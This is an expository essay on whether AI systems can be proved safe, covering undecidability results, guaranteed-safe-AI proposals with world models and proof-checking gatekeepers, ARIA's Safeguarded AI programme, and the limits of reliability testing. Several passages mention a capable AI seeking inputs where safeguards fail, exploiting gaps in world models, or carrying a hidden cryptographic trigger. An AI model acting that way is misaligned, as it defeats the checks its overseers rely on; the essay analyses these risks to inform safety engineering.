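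A particular program may be impossible to prove safe even if it is safe. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and open every circuit breaker if it found one. Nearly all mathematicians would expect it to search forever and do no harm. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that consistent axioms of this strength cannot prove their own consistency, so no proof from those axioms can show that the program is safe. An electricity company needs only one controller that does the job and has been proved safe, so it can reject this program and any others that lack a proof, even though some of them are safe.

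A safety checker needs only two answers, "proved safe" and "don't know". It can be right every time it answers "proved safe", and Rice's theorem implies only that it will sometimes answer "don't know" about a safe program. According to Gumbau Mezquita, no checker can at once be free of errors, recognise every safe system and finish in a reasonable time. Recognising every safe system is usually the least harmful of these to give up, because a company that relies on the checker then loses some choice of products.

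Being able to run any program does not by itself make a machine's behavior undecidable, because the machine may only ever run a very simple program. Writers on AI sometimes miss this distinction. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, for example, claims to prove from Turing's and Gödel's results that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave undecidably.

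*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of results and records whether each has a proof. It marks the impossibility of containing or verifying an AI system as proven. For the impossibility of controlling one, it records a less rigorous proof that holds "under degenerate conditions". Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the results from logic rule out 100 percent guarantees of security. This is correct for a method that has to judge every possible system, but a proof can still give a conditional guarantee for one program and one precise property.

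### Systems designed for checking

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who advocates provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, argues that engineers can avoid the halting problem because they don't need to verify arbitrary software. They can instead design their own software so that its safety can be verified. For example, if every loop in a program has a fixed maximum number of repetitions, engineers know that the program will always stop.

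Melo and colleagues agree, and propose building AI systems that always halt. A standard neural network halts because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. If the input also has a fixed length of L bits, safety is decidable, because a computer could in principle run the network on each of the 2^L possible inputs and check the output. With 20 bits there are about a million inputs, which a computer can check in moments. A grid controller that reads 40 sensors at 16 bits each takes 640 bits of input, so it has more than 10^192 possible inputs, too many for any computer ever to check.

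An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), extends this to agents, which call a network repeatedly and act on the results. Each call halts, but the loop of calls may not. The remedy is a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. Melo, Máximo and colleagues suggest limiting the system so that a check takes about 2^80 steps, and keeping the final states to about 32, few enough for human specialists to study each one. Even 2^80 is optimistic, because a million computers, each doing a billion steps a second, would need 38 years.

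The paper also claims that once a system is sure to halt, its other properties become decidable. This is true only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs another program T for n steps, and issues a harmful command only if T has halted by then. It halts for every n, but it is harmless for every n only if T never halts. A checker that worked for all programs of this kind would again solve the halting problem. The result holds for the networks in the paper because their inputs have a fixed length, but halting alone does not "resolve the undecidability", contrary to the title of the 2025 version.

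Gumbau Mezquita objects to the proposal on other grounds. He accepts that anyone can, in principle, check a single finite system by going through every case, though in the worst case this would take far too long. But no method can check a property across all finite systems, and he argues that a powerful AI system needs a guarantee that covers all of them because it may turn itself into any of them. His argument might apply to an AI system that rewrites itself without restriction. But a grid operator buys one controller and doesn't need a method that can check every other one.

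Melo and colleagues also propose a less demanding alternative to checking every input. A second program, the judge, examines each output, and if it rejects one, the system gives a harmless substitute instead. As long as the judge is correct, the system is safe by construction, whatever the network does. This safeguard blocks outcomes, like the program that rejects commands outside safe limits.

The filter works only if the judge accepts at least one output for every input. A chatbot can always refuse to answer, but the grid has no fail-safe state. If demand already exceeds supply, every available command may cause a blackout, and so may sending none. The filter can then only choose the least harmful command.

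### Safety that takes too long to check

Newer papers claim that even where safety is decidable, it is hopelessly hard to find or check. The most sweeping is Jasper Yao's preprint *The Alignment Trap*, which bases its claim of logical impossibility on an "enumeration paradox". Yao argues that people use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for a task. To teach a system a safety rule, they have to give it examples that cover the rule completely, but they could produce those examples only if they already had the full rule, which they cannot write down.

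This argument is not valid, because people can train a network to recognise cats by labelling photographs correctly, even though nobody can write down the rules for what a cat looks like. Examples do leave gaps, which is a good reason not to expect an absolute guarantee from training alone. But the rule for avoiding a harm can also be far simpler than the rules for doing the job. Nobody can write down everything that goes into a good forecast of electricity demand, but engineers can write "never load this line above its rating" and enforce it without teaching it to the network.

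Yao's next claim is that safe policies have measure zero, which means that a policy (a rule that turns inputs into outputs) picked at random has zero probability of being safe. But exactly correct solutions to ordinary tasks have measure zero too. Suppose a program should double its input x, and it computes w × x. Only w = 2 is exactly right, and a random choice from all the real numbers has zero probability of being 2, but a programmer can simply type it. Training is not a random choice either, although it offers less control than typing in a number.

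Allowing even a small error gives a random choice of w a nonzero chance of success. If the input is between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.01 is acceptable, any w from 1.99 to 2.01 will do. *The Alignment Trap* claims that measure zero carries over to positive tolerances, but its proof reverses the subset relation, treating policies that meet a loose standard as a subset of those that meet a strict one. The preprint's own experiment also counts against the claim. Of 50,000 simple policies chosen at random, 186 (0.372 percent) had a hazard below the chosen safety threshold of 0.01. Safe policies were rare, but random search would find one about every 270 tries.

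The claim about checking is better supported. Yao takes a logical formula with m variables, each either true or false, and builds a policy that acts safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m combinations. Deciding this is coNP-complete, which means that a counterexample can quickly show that the policy is not perfectly safe, but no known method always confirms quickly that none exists. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

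The proof that checking is infeasible covers only error rates below 1/2^m, where m is the number of variables, so the range it covers shrinks as the system becomes more complex. Yao says that people would demand an error rate of one in a billion from a powerful system, and that this is well inside the range. It is inside only when m is 29 or less, and a computer can then quickly check every combination, since there are at most 537 million. With 300 variables, the proof applies only to error rates below about 5 × 10^−91, a standard no one has demanded of any system.

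This kind of hardness also concerns the worst case, and programs solve many large logical formulas in practice. Yao expects this objection and replies that a capable AI system will seek out the worst case, because it looks for situations its designers missed. This reply confuses two kinds of worst case. A capable system may well search for the one input on which a safeguard fails, but the theorem is about policies that are hard to check, and the engineers choose the policy. They can reject one that is too hard to check, just as the electricity company rejected the program that searches for contradictions.

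*The Alignment Trap* describes a policy with a hidden trigger based on a secret cryptographic key, and argues that finding the trigger would be as hard as breaking the cryptography. But the policy it describes misbehaves on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would expose it about 1,023 times out of 1,024. A rarer trigger would be a problem for a utility that buys its controller from a supplier it doesn't trust.

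Despite these errors, other writers have begun to build on the preprint. *The Specification Trap* (2025) reports that Yao "proves five impossibility results" and discusses their cause. Yao said a computer check of the main theorems was still in progress.

Young (2025) makes more modest claims in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, a three-page summary of ongoing work. The first is about whether an AI system can check that it has understood its instructions. If each ambiguous word has two possible meanings, and the instructions limit which meanings go together, then finding a consistent reading is NP-complete, which means that a solution can be checked quickly but no known method always finds one quickly. This is also a worst-case result, and people who write instructions for a grid controller can reduce ambiguity by defining their words.

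Young's second claim is that no specification can fully capture a concept like harm. Let O be whether something is actually harmful, and S what the specification implies. The entropy H(O) measures the uncertainty about O in bits, and the mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that I(O; S) < H(O) for any concept with some ambiguity. For example, if half of all cases are harmful, H(O) is 1 bit, and a specification that correctly classifies 90% of harmful cases and 90% of harmless ones removes about 0.53 bits of uncertainty.

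This is plausible for harm in general, but not for everything that is uncertain beforehand. Whether a power line is above its rating is uncertain until someone measures the current, and then a one-line specification settles the question. A specification can also be incomplete and still prevent the harm. "Keep every line below half its rating" is a poor description of an overload because it forbids many harmless loads, but nobody who follows it will overload a line. Young recommends something similar in the form of physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach that work whatever the software does, like a circuit breaker.

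### Trained networks that nobody designed to be checked

Omohundro's reply works best for software that people write by hand. A programmer can divide the work into small parts, note what each part is supposed to do, and prove that each part does it. Training a neural network produces a long list of numbers without these notes. Nobody designed the network with a proof in mind, so anyone who wants one has to find its structure afterwards. This difficulty is separate from undecidability, because the network still halts and its input still has a fixed length.

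Melo and colleagues suggest checking a network by going through the patterns of which units are on or off, instead of going through its inputs. Many networks consist of simple units with only these two states, and for any fixed pattern the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse. But 300 units allow up to 2^300 patterns, and although many of those never occur, large networks have far more than 300 units.

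Some researchers would prefer to build AI systems from parts proven safe, joined in ways that preserve safety. This approach works well for halting, since a finite chain of steps that each halt also halts. It is harder to apply to safety, because harmless steps can do harm in combination. For example, two harmless answers from a chatbot can add up to instructions for making a poison. Besides halting, the only property they work through in detail is that an output stays between 0 and 1, which a single added step can ensure. Nobody has built a large language model from parts proven to give safe advice.

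A utility that wants to use a trained network must therefore accept a tradeoff. It can replace the network with a simpler program that engineers can check but that forecasts less accurately. It can keep the network small and prove a few narrow properties of it. Or it can leave the network alone and put a filter around it, which takes extra computing time and wrongly rejects some good commands. The proof then covers only the filter, and only for the harms its designers managed to specify.

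Making a general assistant provably safe would mean giving up more, because the judge would have to recognise harmful advice. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge is the main practical difficulty. Many people would rather have the more capable system without a proof, but no theorem requires that choice, which depends on how they weigh risk against usefulness.

### Systems that verify their successors

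Another argument, about AI systems that build their own replacements, rests on a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955. In Brcic and Yampolskiy's summary, a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove that it is sound (that everything it proves is true).

A controller could be designed to take an action only after proving, by a fixed set of rules, that the action is safe. Before handing over to a faster successor that uses the same rules, it should prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. But Löb's theorem implies that the rules can prove "if this action is provably safe, then it is safe" only for actions they can already prove safe. The controller therefore cannot give its successor general approval in advance. It could approve a successor with weaker rules, but the rules would then get weaker with every generation. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described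 this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

The obstacle arises only if the old system has to show that the new one's reasoning is sound. The old system could instead prove that every command from its successor must pass through the same filter, and that proof wouldn't depend on how the successor reasons. People could also check each of the successor's proofs as it arrives, because checking a proof is mechanical and usually much quicker than finding it. Both solutions limit what the successor can do, and neither helps with a harm that nobody can specify.

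Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to prove a related result. For certain kinds of self-modification, no method can determine for every system whether its next change will preserve its safety. He concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, but this does not follow. A controller that switches between a summer program and a winter program never stops changing, but if engineers have proved that both programs and the switch between them are safe, the proof covers the controller for as long as it runs. Engineers cannot have a certificate that holds whatever changes a system makes.

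On the grid, each new version of the controller therefore needs its own proof. The operator can refuse to install a version without one and keep the old version running. Keeping the old version is safe only while its proof's assumptions still fit the grid, which changes as people add power stations and lines.

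## Formal proofs of safety and the models they depend on

A proof about a controller also needs a description of the controller's surroundings, and the proof can be correct even if that description is wrong.

### A proof about a water tank

A town keeps its drinking water in a tank. If the water level falls below 3 m, the pressure is too low for the upper floors of buildings, and if it rises above 7 m, the tank overflows. A controller reads the level at the start of every hour. If the level is below 5 m, the controller pumps in enough water over the next hour to raise it by 2 m, and otherwise it pumps nothing. The town's demand lowers the level by anything from 0 to 2 m an hour. Can engineers prove that the level will always stay between 3 m and 7 m?

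Demand can take any value in its range, so there are infinitely many patterns of demand and no one can try them all.

The proof needs only two cases. Let h be the level at the start of an hour and d the demand during it.

- If h is at least 3 but below 5, the pump adds 2 m and the hour ends at h + 2 − d. Because d is between 0 and 2, this is at least h and at most h + 2, so it is between 3 and 7.
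- If h is between 5 and 7, the pump adds nothing and the hour ends at h − d. This is at least h − 2 and at most h, so it is also between 3 and 7.

An hour that starts in the safe range therefore ends in it, and the next hour starts where that one ended. If the level is safe on the first morning, it will be safe at the end of every hour for ever, whatever the town does with its taps. (Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because the engineers are proving something about one controller that they chose.)

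Suppose that a pipe bursts and 4 m of water drains away in an hour. If the tank started the hour at 4 m, the pump adds 2 m and the tank ends at 2 m. The level ends below 3 m from every safe starting point except exactly 7 m. The proof is still correct, because it guarantees safety only on the condition that the town takes between 0 and 2 m in the hour, and the burst pipe broke that condition.

Another gap, which is easier to miss, is that the proof covers only the level at the end of each hour. If water flows in and out at steady rates, the level moves between two safe values and is safe throughout the hour. But if the hour begins at 3 m and the town uses its whole 2 m in the first ten minutes, at half-time in a football final, the pump will have added only a third of a metre by then. The level drops to about 1.3 m before it recovers, so it becomes unsafe during the hour even though nothing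 broke and demand stayed within its limit.

They could add the burst pipe to their description and try again. If anything from 0 to 4 m can drain away in an hour, the present pump is too weak, because a tank that starts at 3 m could end at 1 m even with the pump on full. A pump that can add 4 m would be enough if the controller always adds exactly 7 − h metres. The level at the end of the hour is then 7 − d, which is between 3 and 7 for any d from 0 to 4. This leaves no margin, so a sensor that reads one centimetre too low could make the tank overflow. If 5 m could drain away, no controller that decides once an hour could guarantee safety, because the possible final levels would span 5 m and the safe range is only 4 m wide.

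Alternatively, the engineers could keep the small pump and estimate how often pipes burst. If the probability of a burst in any hour is at most p, the probability that the level leaves its range within N hours is at most N × p, because the level is safe until the first burst. With p at one in a million, that is about 0.9 percent over a year and 8.8 percent over ten years. The proof establishes the formula for this probabilistic guarantee, but the value of p comes from maintenance records. If bursts are ten times as common as estimated, the bounds should be ten times as high.

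### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that powerful AI systems should come with guarantees like these. Its 17 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, as well as Tegmark and Omohundro. The paper argues that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in a system on which many lives depend, and that AI should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power stations.

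The method starts with a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. For the tank, the world model is the rule that the new level equals the old level plus the water pumped in minus the demand, together with the limits on demand. A world model can include probabilities, and engineers who don't know which of several models is right can use all of them.

The engineers then write a safety specification, which states in the terms of the model what effects are acceptable. "Between 3 m and 7 m at the end of every hour" is a specification. A more ambitious one would forbid the system from taking any action that may plausibly harm a human. It would need formal definitions of harm and causation, which Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge are not easy to write, although theorists have proposed some. The specification should also express how much risk society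 accepts, ideally after people have deliberated together.

The third component is a verifier, which produces the guarantee that the AI system meets the specification in the world model. At best, the guarantee is a proof certificate, a complete argument that people or a simple program can check. The tank's certificate would consist of the range from 3 m to 7 m and the two cases above. Since checking a proof is mechanical, an untrusted AI system can be used to find it. In one design, the system submits each plan with a proof that it is safe, and a small program, the gatekeeper, lets the plan through only if the proof is correct.

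When nobody can find a proof, the verifier may instead provide an upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification, or only an estimate of that limit, which approaches the right value as the computer runs longer. The estimate is the weakest of the three, because it could still be too low when the computer stops.

Dalrymple and colleagues want safety quantified so that governments can set a required level. A regulator might publish a "societal risk curve", which gives the permitted yearly frequency of accidents of each size. For a water supply, the curve might allow a one-day outage once every ten years but a month-long outage only once every 10,000 years.

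The definition also requires the world model to cover all the potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that matter to the specification. This condition is the hardest to meet. The tank's original model failed it by leaving out pipes, since a burst pipe clearly affects the level. No verifier would have discovered the omission, because a verifier only compares the controller with the model, so a person had to think of the pipes.

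Tegmark and Omohundro had made a stronger claim in 2023, that provably safe systems are the only path to controlling AI more capable than people. Omohundro argues that a complex system without a proof of safety very probably has weaknesses, and that sufficiently powerful AI will find and exploit them. They want proofs for physical machines as well as programs. Their examples include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time.

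This is a good argument for having proofs, but it also applies to the assumptions behind them. Even if a proof is correct, an AI system looking for weaknesses can exploit whatever the model leaves out, such as a pipe that nobody included. A proof that a chip will stop working outside a permitted area, for example, needs a model of every way an adversary could defeat the restriction, including heating the chip, cutting it open and bribing a technician. Tegmark and Omohundro's conclusion therefore requires world models that hold up against an intelligent opponent, and those are much harder to build than a model of a tank.

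### What engineers have proved

The best-known verified program is the seL4 kernel. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, puts the work at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly one line per person per day. The proof shows that the kernel meets its specification if the listed assumptions hold, but it does not cover the programs that run on the kernel. For example, a verified kernel will correctly run an autopilot that has the wrong height for a mountain.

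DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested verified software in real vehicles in a programme named HACMS. Hired attackers, known as a red team, then tried to break in. Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of the ARIA programme she directs, that verified components such as seL4 held up under sustained attack, including on a manned helicopter. The red team's failure is strong evidence that the proofs covered what mattered to an attacker, but as a test result it doesn't prove that a better team would fail too. The proofs were about the components' software, and neither they nor the attacks dealt with engine failure or ice on the rotor.

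For the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool to show that flaws in the program's own design would not make it malfunction. The proof did not cover the descent through the Martian atmosphere or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about four-fifths of it.

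Proofs have become easier to produce since 2025. ARIA's call cites a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, for which language models had to write programs and prove them correct. They succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in one programming language, Dafny, but only 27 percent in another, Lean. By October 2026, the models were working on software that people use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. These proofs are about the compiled code, the instructions that the processor carries out. This improves on proofs about source code, because a compiler can turn correct source code into a vulnerable program.

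In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof about the encryption library of Signal, a messaging app. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, AI agents wrote most of the proof and flagged about 1 percent of the code for people to review. Libnanews' *Signal* explains that the result covers one library, compiled for one type of processor running Linux. It does not cover every Signal app or phone, and it assumes that the most basic cryptographic components are correct. Someone who picks up an unlocked phone can also read the messages without breaking any encryption. The Tom's Hardware article's conclusion that "Signal is safe" therefore claims more than was proved.

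The proof runs to about 6.5 million lines and depends on some 26,000 lines that specify what the library should do and describe how the machine works. People have to trust those lines, and there are nearly three times as many of them as lines of code in seL4. DeepMind's researchers sensibly tested the specification by putting two previously fixed bugs back into the library and confirming that the altered versions violated it. This shows that the specification excludes those two bugs, but not that it would exclude every bug that matters.

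Nobody can read 6.5 million lines of proof, so people also have to trust the program that checks them. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how this works in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step against basic axioms. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. The checker is probably the least worrying thing people have to trust, because it is small and thousands of other proofs depend on it.

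The specification is more worrying. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that someone must write down how an application should behave before any AI system can prove that it does, and that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people use it. He also reports that a start-up, &Truth, wants to cut verification from years to hours or days. Its co-founder Clark Barrett co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

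In all these cases, AI systems wrote proofs about ordinary software. Proving something about the AI systems themselves is much harder. Competitions for neural-network verifiers have included an image classifier, VGG-16, with about 138 million parameters. A typical result is a proof that small changes to certain pixels in one photograph will not change the network's label for it. The proof does not cover other photographs. Even a small language model has billions of parameters. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a model of that size is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle.

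He adds that many proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, although computers round them. In the usual number format, for instance, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly more than 0.3. Such errors are normally harmless, but a network performs billions of operations, and a proof that ignores rounding is about a different network from the one that runs.

### Whether the problem only moves to the world model

Critics of guaranteed safe AI mostly accept the mathematics but doubt its connection to the world. Their first objection is that a proof is about symbols. The tank proof, for example, is about the symbol h, and only a sensor connects h to any water. The critics also point out that no physical machine in use comes with a proof of how it will behave in the world. Self-driving cars have no proof that they won't crash, despite heavy investment and an obvious market for one. Mechanical failure rates are estimates,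 and engineers treat them as such.

Supporters answer that a model can be true without being exact. The tank proof worked without a forecast of demand because it covered every value from 0 to 2 m. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for models that, where feasible, err on the side of caution by including everything that could happen and probably some things that could not. Ammann wants the programme's models to handle both uncertainty that people can express as probabilities and uncertainty for which they know only a range. Ammann also plans for monitors that compare incoming readings with the model while the system runs, and for a backup controller that is ready to take over.

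The strength of this answer depends on where the range comes from. Engineers can calculate the most that a pipe of a given width and slope can carry, even if the pipe breaks, and that limit will still hold next year. The limit of 2 m on the town's demand is based only on past demand, so a heatwave or a new factory could break it. A monitor would detect the change quickly, but a backup controller with the same small pump could not refill the tank any faster.

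Critics also argue that the most serious threats from AI are too complex to model. To predict exactly what a new virus would do to people, they say, a computer would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same point about the proposal for DNA synthesisers, saying that proving a piece of DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody yet knows what much of human genetic material does.

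This objection is strongest against a proof that some DNA is harmless, which the proposal doesn't need. A synthesiser could check each order against a list of sequences approved by a biosafety board and refuse everything else. The proof would then have to show that the machine sticks to the list. Some supporters also suggest checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This check would need a model of a tiny patch of cell surface, not a whole body. It would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which must also enter cells, and it would miss DNA that does harm in another way, for example by making bacteria produce a toxin.

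No list of approved sentences would make conversation safe, because even a true statement can mislead when quoted out of context. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI largely concede this. They recommend the approach for subjects that science understands well and in which small disturbances don't grow into large ones, such as power grids and supply chains, and do not offer it as a way to make chatbots safe. That limit is reasonable, but it excludes much of what people use AI for, as well as the risk of manipulation, which is one of the main reasons for worrying about very capable systems. A gatekeeper can limit an AI system to submitting plans with proofs, but then nobody can ask it for advice.

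Data is a further difficulty, because even a perfect model of the body or the brain would need a detailed description of its starting state. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up a million times as much, not counting any data needed to simulate it.

The tank shows why this matters less for some systems than for others. Its proof requires only that the level starts between 3 m and 7 m, and a small change makes it work with an inaccurate sensor. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 10 cm, the controller might pump at a true level of 5.1 m or fail to pump at 4.9 m, and the same two cases then prove that the level stays between 2.9 m and 7.1 m. Engineers who need the original range can build the tank slightly taller and move the outlet slightly lower. But when small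 errors grow quickly, as in weather forecasts, a cautious range soon becomes too wide for the proof to be useful. For example, a prediction that tomorrow's temperature will be between −50 °C and 50 °C is correct but too vague for planning a power supply.

Hatfield-Dodds's main objection, which applies to all of these cases, is that someone who proves an AI system is safe in a world model still has to convince people that the model matches the world. "You've just moved it around a bit," he says of the problem. He would prefer researchers to spend their time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

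Ammann agrees that the difficulty ends up in the specifications and the assumptions around them. According to the thesis, as AI systems take over finding proofs, trust comes to depend on these, and people need to examine them carefully. One strand of the programme funds tools that would help by pointing out hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Supporters add that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down.

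A safety proof can help a lot if the questions it leaves open are easier than the original one. Before the tank proof, an inspector would have had to consider every pattern of demand combined with every level. Afterwards, the inspector only has to check whether more than 2 m can leave the tank in an hour, whether the sensor works, and whether the pump delivers what it should. A plumber can help with all of these. For a general assistant, however, "does this model include every way in which advice can harm someone?" is no easier than "is this assistant safe?", and Hatfield-Dodds is right that a proof would add little.

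He would like to see AI systems write more formally verified software, but he doubts that it could replace machine learning, which does some jobs better than any program people know how to write explicitly. He also does not think that AI would stay safe if developers built it only as a tool that answers questions. Anyone could make the tool control a robot by repeatedly asking it what action to take next and automatically carrying out the answer.

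### The Safeguarded AI programme changes course

ARIA has spent more than two years trying to put guaranteed safe AI into practice. Dalrymple designed its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme and was its first director. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, which would help persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper. ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning, and invited other teams to apply the results. An archived call in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as examples. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports nine research teams in this part of the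 programme, two of them led from Oxford.

By the end of November 2025, ARIA had cancelled the £18 million award. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon arrive without ARIA's help, and that he would probably have rejected all the applicants. The money went instead to an open-source toolkit that people and AI systems can use to write models and specifications and to check proofs.

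ARIA then dropped its planned second call for applications to physical systems. The programme had aimed to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI than a chatbot that anyone can ask anything. That aim made sense only if developers might hold back the riskiest systems, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* states that events have proved that hypothesis false. Ammann's thesis adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient to AI that is already available. It has retreated considerably from seeking guarantees for AI systems themselves, and now seeks them for the software that such systems might attack.

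Cybersecurity is a good place to start. ARIA argues in its call for proposals that an attack made purely by sending data to a computer can succeed only if the code does something its designers did not intend. If engineers can specify everything the code may do and prove that it does nothing else, the attacker has no unintended behavior to exploit. The world model is then mostly a description of a processor, which people designed and can describe far more completely than they can describe a town. Dalrymple adds that researchers find out much sooner whether a piece of software works than whether a physical system does.

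The same document excludes attacks that rely on deceiving staff, on wrongly configured systems, on tampering with suppliers or on physical measurements of a machine. It estimates that purely digital attacks account for only 30 to 40 percent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so even a perfect solution would leave most of that cost in place. ARIA also expects some of its teams' specifications and assumptions to be wrong. In each eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component. An independent red team, which has been able to watch the whole process, then has a week to try to break it.

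The call offered £20 million for three to six teams and the red team. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* asks whether the methods are ready for an effort as large as the one to fix the millennium bug. ARIA has since raised the total to £22 million and chosen eight projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

The plan still includes physical systems, but for later. Ammann still says that balancing energy grids could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and lists water and wastewater, transport signalling and medical devices among possible applications. Ammann acknowledges in the thesis that these applications are hard, and that it may not be feasible to find a conventional proof that a neural network controlling a power grid keeps it stable.

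Ammann suggests instead training a second neural network to find a certificate. Such a certificate would resemble a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a system. If the number falls at every step until the system reaches its target, the system must be heading there. Suppose a controller halves the gap between a room's temperature and its target every minute. The square of that gap then falls to a quarter of its previous value each minute, which shows that the room will settle at the target without anyone having to trace every path its temperature could take. No one can write such a function by hand for a power grid, but a network might learn one, and checking it should be much easier than finding it. The result would still hold only for the model of the grid used in the check.

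The nine original teams are finishing their work, and ARIA said it might extend a few of the projects. One project, on the supply of medicines, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the supply chain. This gives some idea of how much effort it takes to build a world model before anyone can start on a proof. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann has not decided whether to call for applications again before then.

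The closest this work has come to essential services is a formally verified firewall, an idea Dalrymple described in November 2025. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send their signals over dedicated wires, but many now use the internet. A verified firewall could stop an outsider from reaching a pump at a town's water tank, but it would not stop the pump's controller from issuing a bad command or protect against a burst pipe.

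## How far testing can show that a failure is remote

For the water tank, maintenance records could supply the frequency of burst pipes, because pipes burst often enough to count. A grid controller may never black out the country, so there may be no blackouts to count. Engineers can still run the controller for a long time without a blackout and calculate how high its failure rate could be.

### What a failure-free run shows

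Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). This is e^(−3), or about 5 percent, if λ is 3/T, and lower if λ is higher. So after T hours without a failure, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most 3/T.

A controller that has run a national grid for ten years without a blackout has run for 87,600 hours. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate is therefore 3/87,600 per hour, or one blackout every 29,200 hours (about three years and four months). At that confidence level, the record rules out only controllers that would cause blackouts more often than that on average.

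To support aviation's figure of one failure per billion hours, the system would have to run for 3 billion hours without failing. That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 34 years on 10,000 machines. For national grids, the test would take some 1,700 years even if all of the roughly 200 countries ran the same controller. The copies would also have to face different conditions, since 10,000 machines all handling the same winter evening provide little more evidence than one. If a single failure occurred in T hours of testing, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from about 3/T to about 4.7/T, and the test would have to last more than 50% longer. If engineers then changed the software to fix the fault, they would strictly have to start again.

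### Two calculations from 1993

At NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli (1993) did this kind of calculation for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software does not wear out, so any fault is there from the start. It appears to fail at random because its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order and a few of them trigger a fault. Butler and Finelli assumed that every input has the same probability of causing a failure. If the number of inputs per hour is steady, this gives the constant failure rate used above. They add that even more testing is necessary if the probability changes over time.

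Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that a system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers with one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait would be 114 years, but Butler and Finelli wrote that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

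They also considered whether testers could save time by extrapolating from how much less often a program fails each time programmers remove a bug. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to about 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight-control program that receives ten inputs a second needs that probability to be about 2.8 × 10^−15. If the trend continued, programmers would reach this level after removing 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

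Slow systems are an exception if testers can run them faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because flight controls are not slow, and because testers also need time to determine whether each answer is right. The case is more relevant to a power grid, where a program that schedules power stations once a day could work through some 400 million simulated days in 1.3 years. A program that corrects the grid's frequency several times a second could be sped up far less. However, the simulated days would have to resemble the real days the program would face, including days unlike any in the records.

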